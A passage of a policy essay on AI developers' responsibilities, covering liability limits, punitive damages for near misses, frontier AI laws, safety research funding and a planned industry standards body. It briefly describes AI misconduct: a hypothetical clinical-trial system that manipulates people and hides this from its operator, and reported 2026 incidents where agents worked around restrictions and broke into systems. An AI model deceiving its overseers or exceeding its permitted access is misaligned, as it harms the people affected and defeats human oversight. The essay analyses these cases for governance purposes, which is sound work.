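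Even strict liability gives a developer too little incentive to prevent harm larger than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth. A precaution costing $2 billion a year that halved the chance of the accident would reduce expected harm by $5 billion a year but save the developer only $0.5 billion, so a developer that considered only its own finances would not buy it. A precaution that halved the damage to $500 billion would save the developer nothing, because the accident would still bankrupt it.

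Lawyers call a firm in this position judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that the practical question is whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. Some developers probably could. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reports that Meta agreed in 2026 to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. A developer that depends on investors for its cash may be less able to pay. But $20 billion is far below the cost of the worst accidents people fear, and after some of those there might be no working court to sue in.

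### Charging for near misses

Weil's answer is to collect the money earlier, a proposal he first made in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If an AI system did limited harm in a way that revealed a danger of much greater harm, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

He gives the example of an AI system that a drug company uses to run a clinical trial. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining without telling anyone at the company, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. A court can put a dollar value on those injuries, but the case also shows that the system deceives people to reach its goal. A more capable system might have hidden this tendency until it could do far more damage.

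The charge depends on how many such near misses, or "warning shots", there are for each catastrophe. Let H be the cost of the catastrophe, n the expected number of warning shots per catastrophe, and M the most that the developer and its insurers can pay. The charge for each warning shot must be H/n. They can pay this only if H/n is at most M, so the scheme can cover catastrophes costing up to n × M.

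If a disaster would kill a million people and each life is valued at $10 million, H is $10 trillion. In this example, M is $20 billion. With 1,000 warning shots per disaster, the developer would owe $10 billion for each, which it could just about pay. With only ten, it would owe $1 trillion for each, and the scheme fails. Weil accepts this limit and illustrates it with the same two ratios. If warning shots turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies do.

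*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises several objections to punitive damages of this kind. They would have no precedent and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms that reliably indicate a larger risk may be hard to find. The signal to developers would also be noisy, because they would have to guess how a future jury might estimate the probability of a disaster that hadn't happened. The paper argues instead for a government scheme that charges developers directly for the risk. This would show them more clearly what to fix, but it needs equally difficult risk estimates.

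Developers might also eliminate the warning shots without eliminating the risk. A filter that caught the clinical-trial system's dishonest messages would prevent the lawsuit but leave the system as deceptive as before. Weil discusses this problem in the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his online summary of the article. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This is sensible in principle, but it requires courts to make another estimate.

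The 2026 break-ins look quite like the warning shots Weil had in mind, because the direct harm seems to have been modest and the agents had worked around restrictions. They are mildly encouraging for his proposal because they suggest near misses may be fairly common. But American law currently reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and has no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks changing this will probably take legislation.

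### What the law requires

Governments can regulate AI before an accident happens. In 2019 Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI, and they doubted that regulators would understand the technology well enough to write good rules. There is now much more regulation. CSIS describes the European and Californian rules, and the law firm Wiley summarises New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan that Australia announced on 10 November 2026.

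| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Act in force; signing the code is optional | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect January 2027 | No draft law yet |
| Models covered by the main duties | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or designated by the EU's AI Office | Over 10²⁶ operations, from developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California | Undecided |
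| Harms covered | Include serious harm to one person, disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | As in California | "Serious risks", undefined |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | "Rapidly", undefined |

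The thresholds determine which developers have to comply. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The real number is probably higher, since developers often don't publish how much computing power they used.

Both American laws are mainly about disclosure. They require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but they set no standard for how safe the models must be, so a developer can comply by following a weak framework. New York's fines are also small. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover, and the maximum for later violations is $3 million. Private individuals can't sue under the act. Still, journalists, investors and the state's attorney general can hold a company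 to a published framework, and without the law it could choose not to publish one.

California's law covers harm before release. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the development and storage of models, and large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. But the law probably wouldn't have required a report of something like the Australian breach. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It isn't clear that getting around a restriction during training would qualify. In Europe, a similar breach might have to be reported within five days under the code's rule for serious cybersecurity breaches.

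Australia designed its plan with the breach in mind. Frontier companies operating there would have to:

- maintain security throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents
- publish safety frameworks
- keep up with changes in the rules

The incidents developers report would include "misaligned behaviour", where a system acts against its developer's intentions, even if no one is hurt. According to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a government review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model behaved harmfully and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop this.

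Harsh penalties can discourage prompt reporting, because a company that expects prosecution has a reason to keep quiet. The parliamentary committee that advised the government recommended wider limits on how the authorities could use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that disclosed it. The announcement doesn't mention such limits, although the government has agreed to explore them.

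A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules, as Askell and colleagues warn. Australia's plan partly avoids this by regulating every frontier company that wants to operate there, wherever it is based. A developer must then comply or give up its Australian customers, but Australia is a small market, so it has less leverage than the EU or the United States.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

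Because the American laws let developers write their own safety frameworks, developers' obligations depend largely on what they are willing to promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it replaced that commitment in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

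There is a reasonable case for the change. In the earlier example of three developers, the combined risk barely fell when a careful developer eliminated its own share. A careful developer that paused would lose most of its business for that small gain, and its customers might go to the careless developer. If the careless developer then expanded and took more risks, the pause could increase the combined risk.

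But the condition means that Anthropic would no longer be committed to stopping when its rivals are close behind, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. If every developer adopted the same policy and none had a clear lead, none would have to pause, even if all thought their models unsafe and would have liked to stop together. And if a developer must take precautions because it causes the risk, a rival's carelessness doesn't obviously weaken that obligation, any more than a factory may pollute a river because the factory upstream does. A rival's conduct is more relevant to whether a pause would do any good.

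California's law would allow a large developer to make such a change to its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Whether the obligation ends here

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic argument against asking companies for more in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that executives work for the shareholders. If they spend the company's money on a social cause, they are in effect taxing shareholders, customers or staff and deciding how to use the proceeds, which he considered a job for elected governments. Shareholders who support the cause can give their own money. Friedman also dismissed the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He thought it showed that the people making it had failed to persuade their fellow citizens.

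Friedman's objection is a serious one against making AI developers pay for public goods such as epidemic preparedness, but it also counts against much of their duty to make their own products and operations safe. He thought a company misunderstood its responsibility if it cut pollution further than the law required or its own interests justified, and accident risk resembles pollution. He did expect companies to follow "ethical custom" as well as the law, and one could argue that custom already forbids exposing strangers to catastrophic danger. If it doesn't, a developer would owe only the safety measures that are legally required or profitable, and United States law does not yet require much.

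Friedman's argument is strongest when governments write the rules independently of the companies that have to follow them. CSIS found that the strictest American state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In California and New York, the bills lost their requirements for outside evaluation amid industry opposition. When companies have helped weaken the rules, the lack of a stricter rule is poor evidence that the public wanted nothing more from them.

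Meta's position is more demanding than Friedman's. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, replied that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. He argued that a lab that neglects alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, will fall behind, and that labs face "significant" liability if their models cause harm. As evidence, he said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without asking other companies to do the same. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile planning a joint standards body. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta believes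 each company should instead take responsibility for its own products.

Zuckerberg is right that a developer can be careful without waiting for its rivals. Coordination also warrants some distrust, because companies that agree to slow down may be protecting themselves from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law.

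The problem with Meta's view is that developers share some risks, and careful developers can't make up for a careless one by working on their own products. Existing methods also limit how careful developers can be. Weil, who has more faith in liability than most, still expects most developers to underinvest in safety research even if they have to pay for the harm their own systems do.

Some of the risk a developer creates reaches the public through other companies' products. Weil's example is Meta's release of the weights of its Llama 3.1 model, along with information about how it was developed. The release plausibly helped other developers catch up with the leading labs, which might then have rushed out their own products carelessly. If one of those products hurt someone, the victim could not realistically sue Meta. A developer can therefore help to cause harm beyond what its own products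 do. This means somebody has to pay for shared safety work, though it doesn't prove that developers should pay rather than taxpayers.

Zuckerberg's case depends on developers already bearing enough of the risk to be careful. This is plausible for ordinary harms, since a chatbot that insults customers quickly loses its maker money, and the Muse delay suggests that the pressure can affect decisions. The financial part of the argument fails for catastrophes wherever a developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages.

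A disaster large enough to kill everyone would also kill the people who run AI companies, which gives them a powerful reason to avoid it. Askell and colleagues note that such a disaster is, to that extent, not an externality, but they add that companies could still give it too little weight. Suppose a founder is willing to accept a 1 percent chance of dying in return for enormous wealth and a place in history. Some mountaineers have accepted worse odds. The founder's decision exposes eight billion other people to the same risk, and most of them would get a much smaller reward or none. A founder who expects a rival to take the same risk anyway may also see little point in holding back.

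The 2026 break-ins give some evidence of how strong these incentives are. OpenAI had customers, a reputation and possible lawsuits to think about when its prototype got into the Australian health website, but it still took about three months to tell the government.

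## Funding safety research that others can use

Even a developer that had to pay for all the harm its own models caused would have little reason to fund research that made other developers' models safer. Any rival can apply published research, so the developer that pays for it gets only part of the benefit.

### Why a firm stops too early

Suppose that spending G million dollars on safety research produces benefits worth 20√G million dollars, counting everyone who gains. Spending $1 million then produces $20 million of benefits, but doubling those benefits to $40 million takes $4 million. Each extra million achieves less than the one before because the best projects come first.

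Spending more is worthwhile as long as the next dollar produces more than a dollar of benefit. Under this formula, the next dollar produces 10/√G dollars of benefit, which falls to one dollar when G reaches 100, so the best amount to spend is $100 million.

Now suppose that a single firm pays the full cost but captures 10 percent of the benefits, while the rest go to its rivals and the public. The next dollar is worth 1/√G dollars to the firm, so it stops spending at $1 million. More generally, a firm that captures a share s of the benefits will spend 100s² million dollars.

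| Share of benefits the firm captures | What it spends | Total benefits | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $20 million | $19 million |
| 50% | $25 million | $100 million | $75 million |
| 100% | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |

Adding more firms doesn't raise spending by itself. Once one firm has spent $1 million, another dollar of spending would return less than a dollar to any other firm that captures 10 percent of the benefits, so the others spend nothing. If five such firms agreed to split the cost, they would together capture half the benefits and want to spend $25 million. Each would pay $5 million and receive $10 million in benefits, for a net gain of $5 million. But if one pulled out, the other four would still want to spend $16 million, and the firm that left would gain $8 million without paying anything. Each firm therefore has an incentive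 to leave. Even if all five stayed, they would spend only a quarter of the best amount, because half the benefits go to people outside the group.

The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out several reasons a real firm might spend more. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that a good reputation for safety helps a company attract staff and customers. Research may also help it comply with regulations. Some safety work also improves the product, which raises the firm's share of the benefits. In the table, a firm that captures half the benefits spends 25 times as much as one that captures a tenth, so we should expect developers to put most of their research money into work that also helps them sell their products.

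Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all founded partly out of concern about large-scale AI risks, and some of their researchers would presumably do safety work even if it earned the company nothing. Delaney and colleagues left these motives out of their analysis because it wasn't clear how they would affect the choice of topics and companies may become more driven by profit as the stakes rise.

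The formula also assumes that the firm publishes what it finds. A firm can capture a larger share of the benefits by keeping a result secret, but the total benefits are then smaller because nobody else can use it. A firm with a strong incentive to do research may therefore have no incentive to share it.

### What companies study

Delaney and colleagues looked for papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with a large public archive of research papers, for work from January 2022 to July 2024. They counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at one of the companies. They found 80 and sorted them into eleven areas.

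| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better ways of training models on human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internal numbers) | 19 |
| Robustness (behaving acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI that are safer from the start) | 2 |
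| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 |
| Control (keeping a model harmless even if it works against its developer) | 0 |

The top four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers. Human feedback comes first, as expected from the calculation, since it makes chatbots more helpful as well as less offensive. Interpretability fits the calculation less well because its commercial benefits are indirect and most customers never see it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may reflect the company's values and history. If so, staff motives can visibly affect what a company researches.

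A low count does not necessarily mean that companies will go on neglecting an area. Delaney and colleagues expected more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, partly because these fit companies' incentives or would do so as models became more capable. They named three areas where they didn't expect incentives to improve much:

- Model organisms bring little commercial benefit and may cause alarm. They can also create legal risk, because a company that has shown how its product might be unsafe is easier to sue for negligence if the product later fails.
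- Multi-agent safety suffers from unclear blame. When several companies' systems interact and something goes wrong, it may not be obvious whose system was at fault.
- Safety by design is slow, speculative work that could mean abandoning the methods on which the companies have built their business.

The legal risk of studying model organisms complicates the case for liability, because liability may discourage a developer from publicly investigating flaws in its products.

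The counts have serious limits. They exclude unpublished work, and some safety research stays unpublished for good reasons, such as the risk that a paper on resisting attacks could help attackers. Each paper went into a single area even if it was relevant to several. The first-author rule also excluded some work. The zero for multi-agent safety is misleading because Google DeepMind had a team studying interactions between agents and had published tests of cooperation. One or two more papers would substantially change the results for areas at the bottom of the table.

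Other funders may support safety research that companies neglect. The British government's research agency ARIA, for example, had put £59 million into one approach to safety by design, which seeks mathematical proof that a system's risk is below a set level.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is a larger study that covers a wider range of harms, comparing five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Strauss, Moure and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to safety, then had an OpenAI language model confirm that each paper was relevant and assign it to a category. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

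Company research was concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release. Universities did far more of the influential work on bias. Strauss and colleagues say this broadly confirms the earlier findings, which is true of where company research is concentrated. But the two groups disagree about what is missing. Delaney and colleagues worried about too little work on deceptive models and interacting agents. Strauss and colleagues worried about misinformation, addictive chatbots and medical errors, and think companies' concern with existential risk has drawn attention away from these problems. A funder can't settle that disagreement by counting papers, because it depends on which harms matter most.

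Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers on generative AI, not just those on safety, for terms related to high-risk uses and behaviour. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of four authors got credit for half a paper.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
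| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Papers on all the high-risk topics, including a few not shown here, made up about 4 percent of the companies' output and 6 percent of the universities'. By this measure, the universities did only slightly better than the companies, whose neglect Strauss and colleagues call severe. Universities produced more than six times as many papers on misinformation as companies did, but only slightly more on accuracy. Relative to their total output, companies did about twice as much work on accuracy as universities. The calculation predicts this difference, since customers will pay for accurate answers, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people.

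These counts are rough too. A keyword search picks up any abstract that mentions hospitals, and only about a quarter of the medical papers and a fifth of the financial ones were about safety or reliability. The data also lack the full record of one of OpenAI's best-known papers, which is about training models to follow instructions and had about 13,000 citations.

About 16 percent of companies' generative AI papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of universities' papers, which suggests that companies do not neglect safety altogether. Companies' papers were also cited more, an average of 78 times each compared with 22. However, the safety and reliability category includes alignment work that helps to make a product useful, so companies could have reached 16 percent without doing much for anyone else.

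Companies may also be sharing less of their research. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence of a general fall in AI publications between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back research for competitive reasons. If this has continued, published papers are now a worse guide to what companies study, and rivals and universities have less to build on.

The second Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a more recent report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes safety practices for multi-agent systems as less mature than others and still under study. This expert opinion supports the earlier worry about multi-agent safety, but it doesn't show whether companies are still neglecting it. Companies probably have more incentive to work on it now that they have begun to sell agents that act on their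 own, a change that Delaney and colleagues expected to make the topic more relevant to them.

The Singapore report also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, getting developers to use these methods would have helped more than a new technique, which is a reason not to expect too much from research.

### What public money should pay for

If companies already pay for research that improves their products, a government that funds the same work may achieve little. Suppose it gives a university £1 million for a study of human feedback that a developer would otherwise have done itself. The developer saves £1 million, and roughly the same research gets done, though perhaps more of it is public.

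Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, advise governments, international bodies and charitable foundations to favour alignment work that reduces large-scale risk a lot relative to how much it increases models' usefulness. They expect companies to neglect such work because of competition and externalities, although they did not try to measure the externalities. They add that it is easy to see when a model becomes more useful, but hard to see when a rare disaster becomes less likely. If companies neglect an area, its easiest discoveries probably haven't been made yet, so public money should achieve more there.

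Their examples include detecting when a system is behaving in a new way, preventing systems from seeking more power than they need, and studying model organisms. But they don't recommend funding only these. Experts disagree about which projects reduce risk the most, and as funders take up the best projects, the next best will often also make AI more useful.

The advice is sensible, but a ratio can mislead a funder who applies it mechanically. A project that barely reduces risk and does nothing for usefulness has an excellent ratio but is still a waste of money. A funder wants to know how much risk reduction a grant will buy that nobody else would have paid for. The ratio is useful because it gives a clue to whether someone else would have paid.

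Research that makes AI systems safer can still increase the danger to the public. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the public to benefit. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $30 million and bring society as a whole, including the developer, $50 million. The expected harm is $400 million, of which the developer bears a tenth. The developer expects to lose $40 million and earn $30 million, so it doesn't release the model. Then a new technique halves the expected harm to $200 million. The developer's expected loss falls to $20 million, so it releases the model, and society as a whole is an expected $150 million worse off.

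This is a weak argument against safety research, because everyone would have gained if the technique had reduced the expected harm to $20 million. But it does mean that research works better alongside rules on release, such as the licences Guest and colleagues suggest, which would let a regulator block a deployment.

Guest and colleagues also point out that some results could help people build more dangerous systems as well as safer ones. A funder might share such results only with groups working on safeguards, which would turn a public good into a club good. Guest and colleagues admit that this conflicts with scientific openness and makes results harder to check, so it will often be the wrong choice.

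### What developers have given

The best-documented shared fund is the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million, and by February 2026 it had £27 million from governments, charities and companies, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of about £450,000 each. Contributors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

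Some of the grants fill gaps that the studies of published papers identified. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on an AI system meant to be safe by design. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The designers are training the checking part to have as little agency as possible. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives around AI systems.

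Other grants are harder to classify. A group at Stanford is testing a method that might make it easier to predict and steer the outcome of training. It will also test whether a related change can make training faster and improve performance. This work could be valuable for safety, but companies would want it anyway, so it is a less obvious use of public money by the standard that Guest and colleagues propose. It might still be worthwhile if no company would have tried this method, or if a company would have kept the results to itself.

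OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total and enough for about 12 average grants. Its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The grant was about 0.04 percent of a year's revenue at that rate.

This comparison, which makes the grant look very small, is unfair to OpenAI in some ways. Revenue isn't profit, and the figure leaves out the company's spending on in-house safety research. Some of that research is purely for its own products, but whatever OpenAI publishes also contributes to other people's work. Strauss and colleagues credited OpenAI with only 64 generative AI papers in just over five years, but those papers had 17,709 citations, nearly as many as Stanford's 828 papers had. OpenAI may well have helped other researchers more by publishing than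 by giving grants. But citations don't show how much of that help was with safety, and OpenAI would have done much of the research anyway.

The non-profit that controls OpenAI plans to give away far more. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the following year, after an earlier pledge of $25 billion with no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Only part of the $1 billion is for safety research. The money is also for health research and for dealing with AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, among other things. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that one programme covers model safety, tools for young users and preparation for biological threats, and the foundation had not yet said how much each would get.

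Developers have also tried to pool their money through the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in October 2023 with more than $10 million from several leading developers and philanthropists. The fund resembles the five-firm agreement in the calculation and has the same weakness, since a developer can use the results without paying. Its record is less clear than the Alignment Project's. Observer reports that OpenAI's non-profit gave $1 million in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, "which has since disbanded", a phrase that could refer to the fund or the institute. In the same year, the non-profit gave $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very advanced AI. Together these grants made up about a quarter of the $7.6 million it gave away.

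A shared fund can also stop after a single round. When OpenAI's grant was announced, the British government expected to open a second round of the Alignment Project that summer, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants. This makes it harder for universities to hire people for work that takes many years, such as safety by design.

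### Gifts of computing power and access

Companies often give computing power or access to their models instead of money. Amazon's cloud business offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in computing credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation and partner in the project. Channel NewsAsia's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that in October 2026 the chipmaker pledged computing worth that amount over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia isn't a frontier developer, but the stated value of its pledge averages $50 million a year, more than that of the whole Alignment Project.

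In the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic together promised a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million worth of computing, credits for using their models, access to the models, and technical support. None of it is cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A gift like this may cost the donor much less than its stated value. Suppose a developer gives a laboratory credits with a list price of £100 million, and running the models costs the developer £40 million. If the laboratory would never have bought the credits, the gift costs the developer £40 million, or £20 million if the laboratory uses only half of them. The cost could be higher if computing power is so scarce that the developer has to turn away paying customers. Researchers who learn to use the donor's models may also go on using them, which would benefit the donor. Nvidia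 will provide its computing through its British cloud partners, so the gift should bring them some business too, and Nvidia presents support for the country's computing industry as one of the benefits.

A gift's usefulness to researchers matters more than what it costs, and that usefulness depends on the research. Credits can't be used to pay salaries, so they do little for a university group with no money for staff. Delaney and colleagues note that much interpretability research doesn't need the largest models, so academics can do it without special help. Other research requires access that only the developer can give. For example, an outsider studying whether a chatbot encourages dependence needs records of how people use it, which funding can't provide if the company won't release them.

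Strauss and colleagues think this kind of data is the most important thing companies could share. They propose giving approved academics limited samples, with privacy protections, and letting regulators demand more. Companies have a reason to refuse, because the records might show harm that leads to lawsuits, so the proposal would give them some legal protection in return for sharing. That would help researchers, but it could leave injured people worse off if the protection were too broad.

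### Who chooses, and whether money buys influence

A developer that chooses which researchers to fund can favour questions whose answers are unlikely to embarrass it. The Alignment Project's arrangements reduce this risk. AISI sets the research priorities, and it reports that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI has said that its money doesn't influence selection and pays for more of the projects that pass. Renaissance Philanthropy, an outside organisation, administers the grant.

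OpenAI also gave a good reason for wanting independent researchers: they can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". The LawZero grant is mild evidence that this happens, because LawZero is trying to build something quite different from the agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

Complete separation is probably impossible in such a small field. The project's advisory board includes Bengio, who founded LawZero, and Zico Kolter, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. An advisory board doesn't necessarily choose grants, and there is no sign that either man influenced a decision in which he had an interest. But the people who know most about alignment often work for developers, advise them or run organisations that need funding. The Singapore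 Consensus has the same problem, because its steering committee includes a member from the Frontier Model Forum and its contributors include staff from several leading developers. Developers can therefore influence which research is considered important even if they fund none of it.

Good contracts can protect researchers once a project has started. In November 2026 OpenAI promised $2 million for research on AI and children, under terms that let the research teams control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). These terms are better than those Strauss and colleagues describe as typical of academic partnerships, where the company restricts access and has to approve publication. But they don't protect a researcher who hopes for another grant next year. A researcher who depends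 on a developer for access to its models has the same problem, because the developer could withdraw that access after an awkward result.

Charitable funding avoids only some of these pressures. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares has no direct say in what an investigator finds, but a sufficiently damaging finding could lower the value of the shares that would fund the next investigation.

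## Paying for standards, testing and audits

A standard, such as a common format for reporting accidents, is of very little use until several developers adopt it, whereas a developer can use a good safety method even if nobody else does. Whoever writes the standard also gains some power over the companies that have to follow it, which isn't usually true of someone who writes a research paper.

### How standards differ from research

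Suppose six developers test whether their models can help with a cyberattack. If they all use the same test, a customer or regulator can compare any two models, which makes 15 possible comparisons. If three use one test and three use another, only 6 comparisons are possible, although the developers have done just as much testing. If each develops its own test, no comparisons are possible, and the industry has paid to develop six tests instead of one.

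A standard can also raise competitors' costs. Suppose complying costs $50 million a year, whatever the size of the company. That is 0.25 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, and 25 percent for one that earns $200 million. The larger developer might support the standard just to drive the smaller one out of the market. A rule can also exclude competitors by requiring something they can't do. For example, a rule might require developers to watch for abuse of their models and cut off the people responsible. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do this, but one that releases its weights can't, because anybody can run a copy. The rule would therefore exclude open models. There are real safety arguments for that, but it would also benefit the companies that sell access to closed models.

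The two motives can be hard to separate even afterwards. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a private association might approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting, and plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that Allied Tube, the largest of these companies, had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. The jury also found that the company had subverted the process, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused to exempt the company from antitrust law.

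Whether standards and tests are public goods depends on which part of the work one means.

| What the money buys | Kind of good | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A standard that anyone can read and use | Public good | One developer's use leaves the text intact for the rest |
| A standard that only paying members can read | Club good | Members share it and outsiders can't see it |
| Secret test questions | Club good | Testers can reuse them, but only while developers can't train on the answers |
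| An evaluator's time | Private good | Someone testing one model can't test another at the same moment |
| Published test results | Public good | Everyone can learn from them |
| A safety certificate | Mostly private | It helps its holder win customers from rivals that lack one |

Publishing research results usually makes them more useful, but secret test questions are an exception because publishing them can ruin the test.

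An audit of a developer's own model is part of that developer's operations, even when an outside party does it. Money for developing a test that others can use is a contribution to a public good.

Who pays, who writes the rules and who checks that developers follow them are separate questions. In American company accounting, each company pays its own auditor, but one outside body writes the accounting rules and another inspects the auditors. Developers could likewise pay for most AI oversight without writing the rules or choosing the inspectors.

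### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called on the United States to create a body that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. He said the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

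The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) that by late September the three companies were planning to set up their own body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027. In early December there was no reliable report that it had launched.

The companies at first wanted federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's story, reports that the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

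On the plans that 李 describes, the authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accredit auditors and auditing firms

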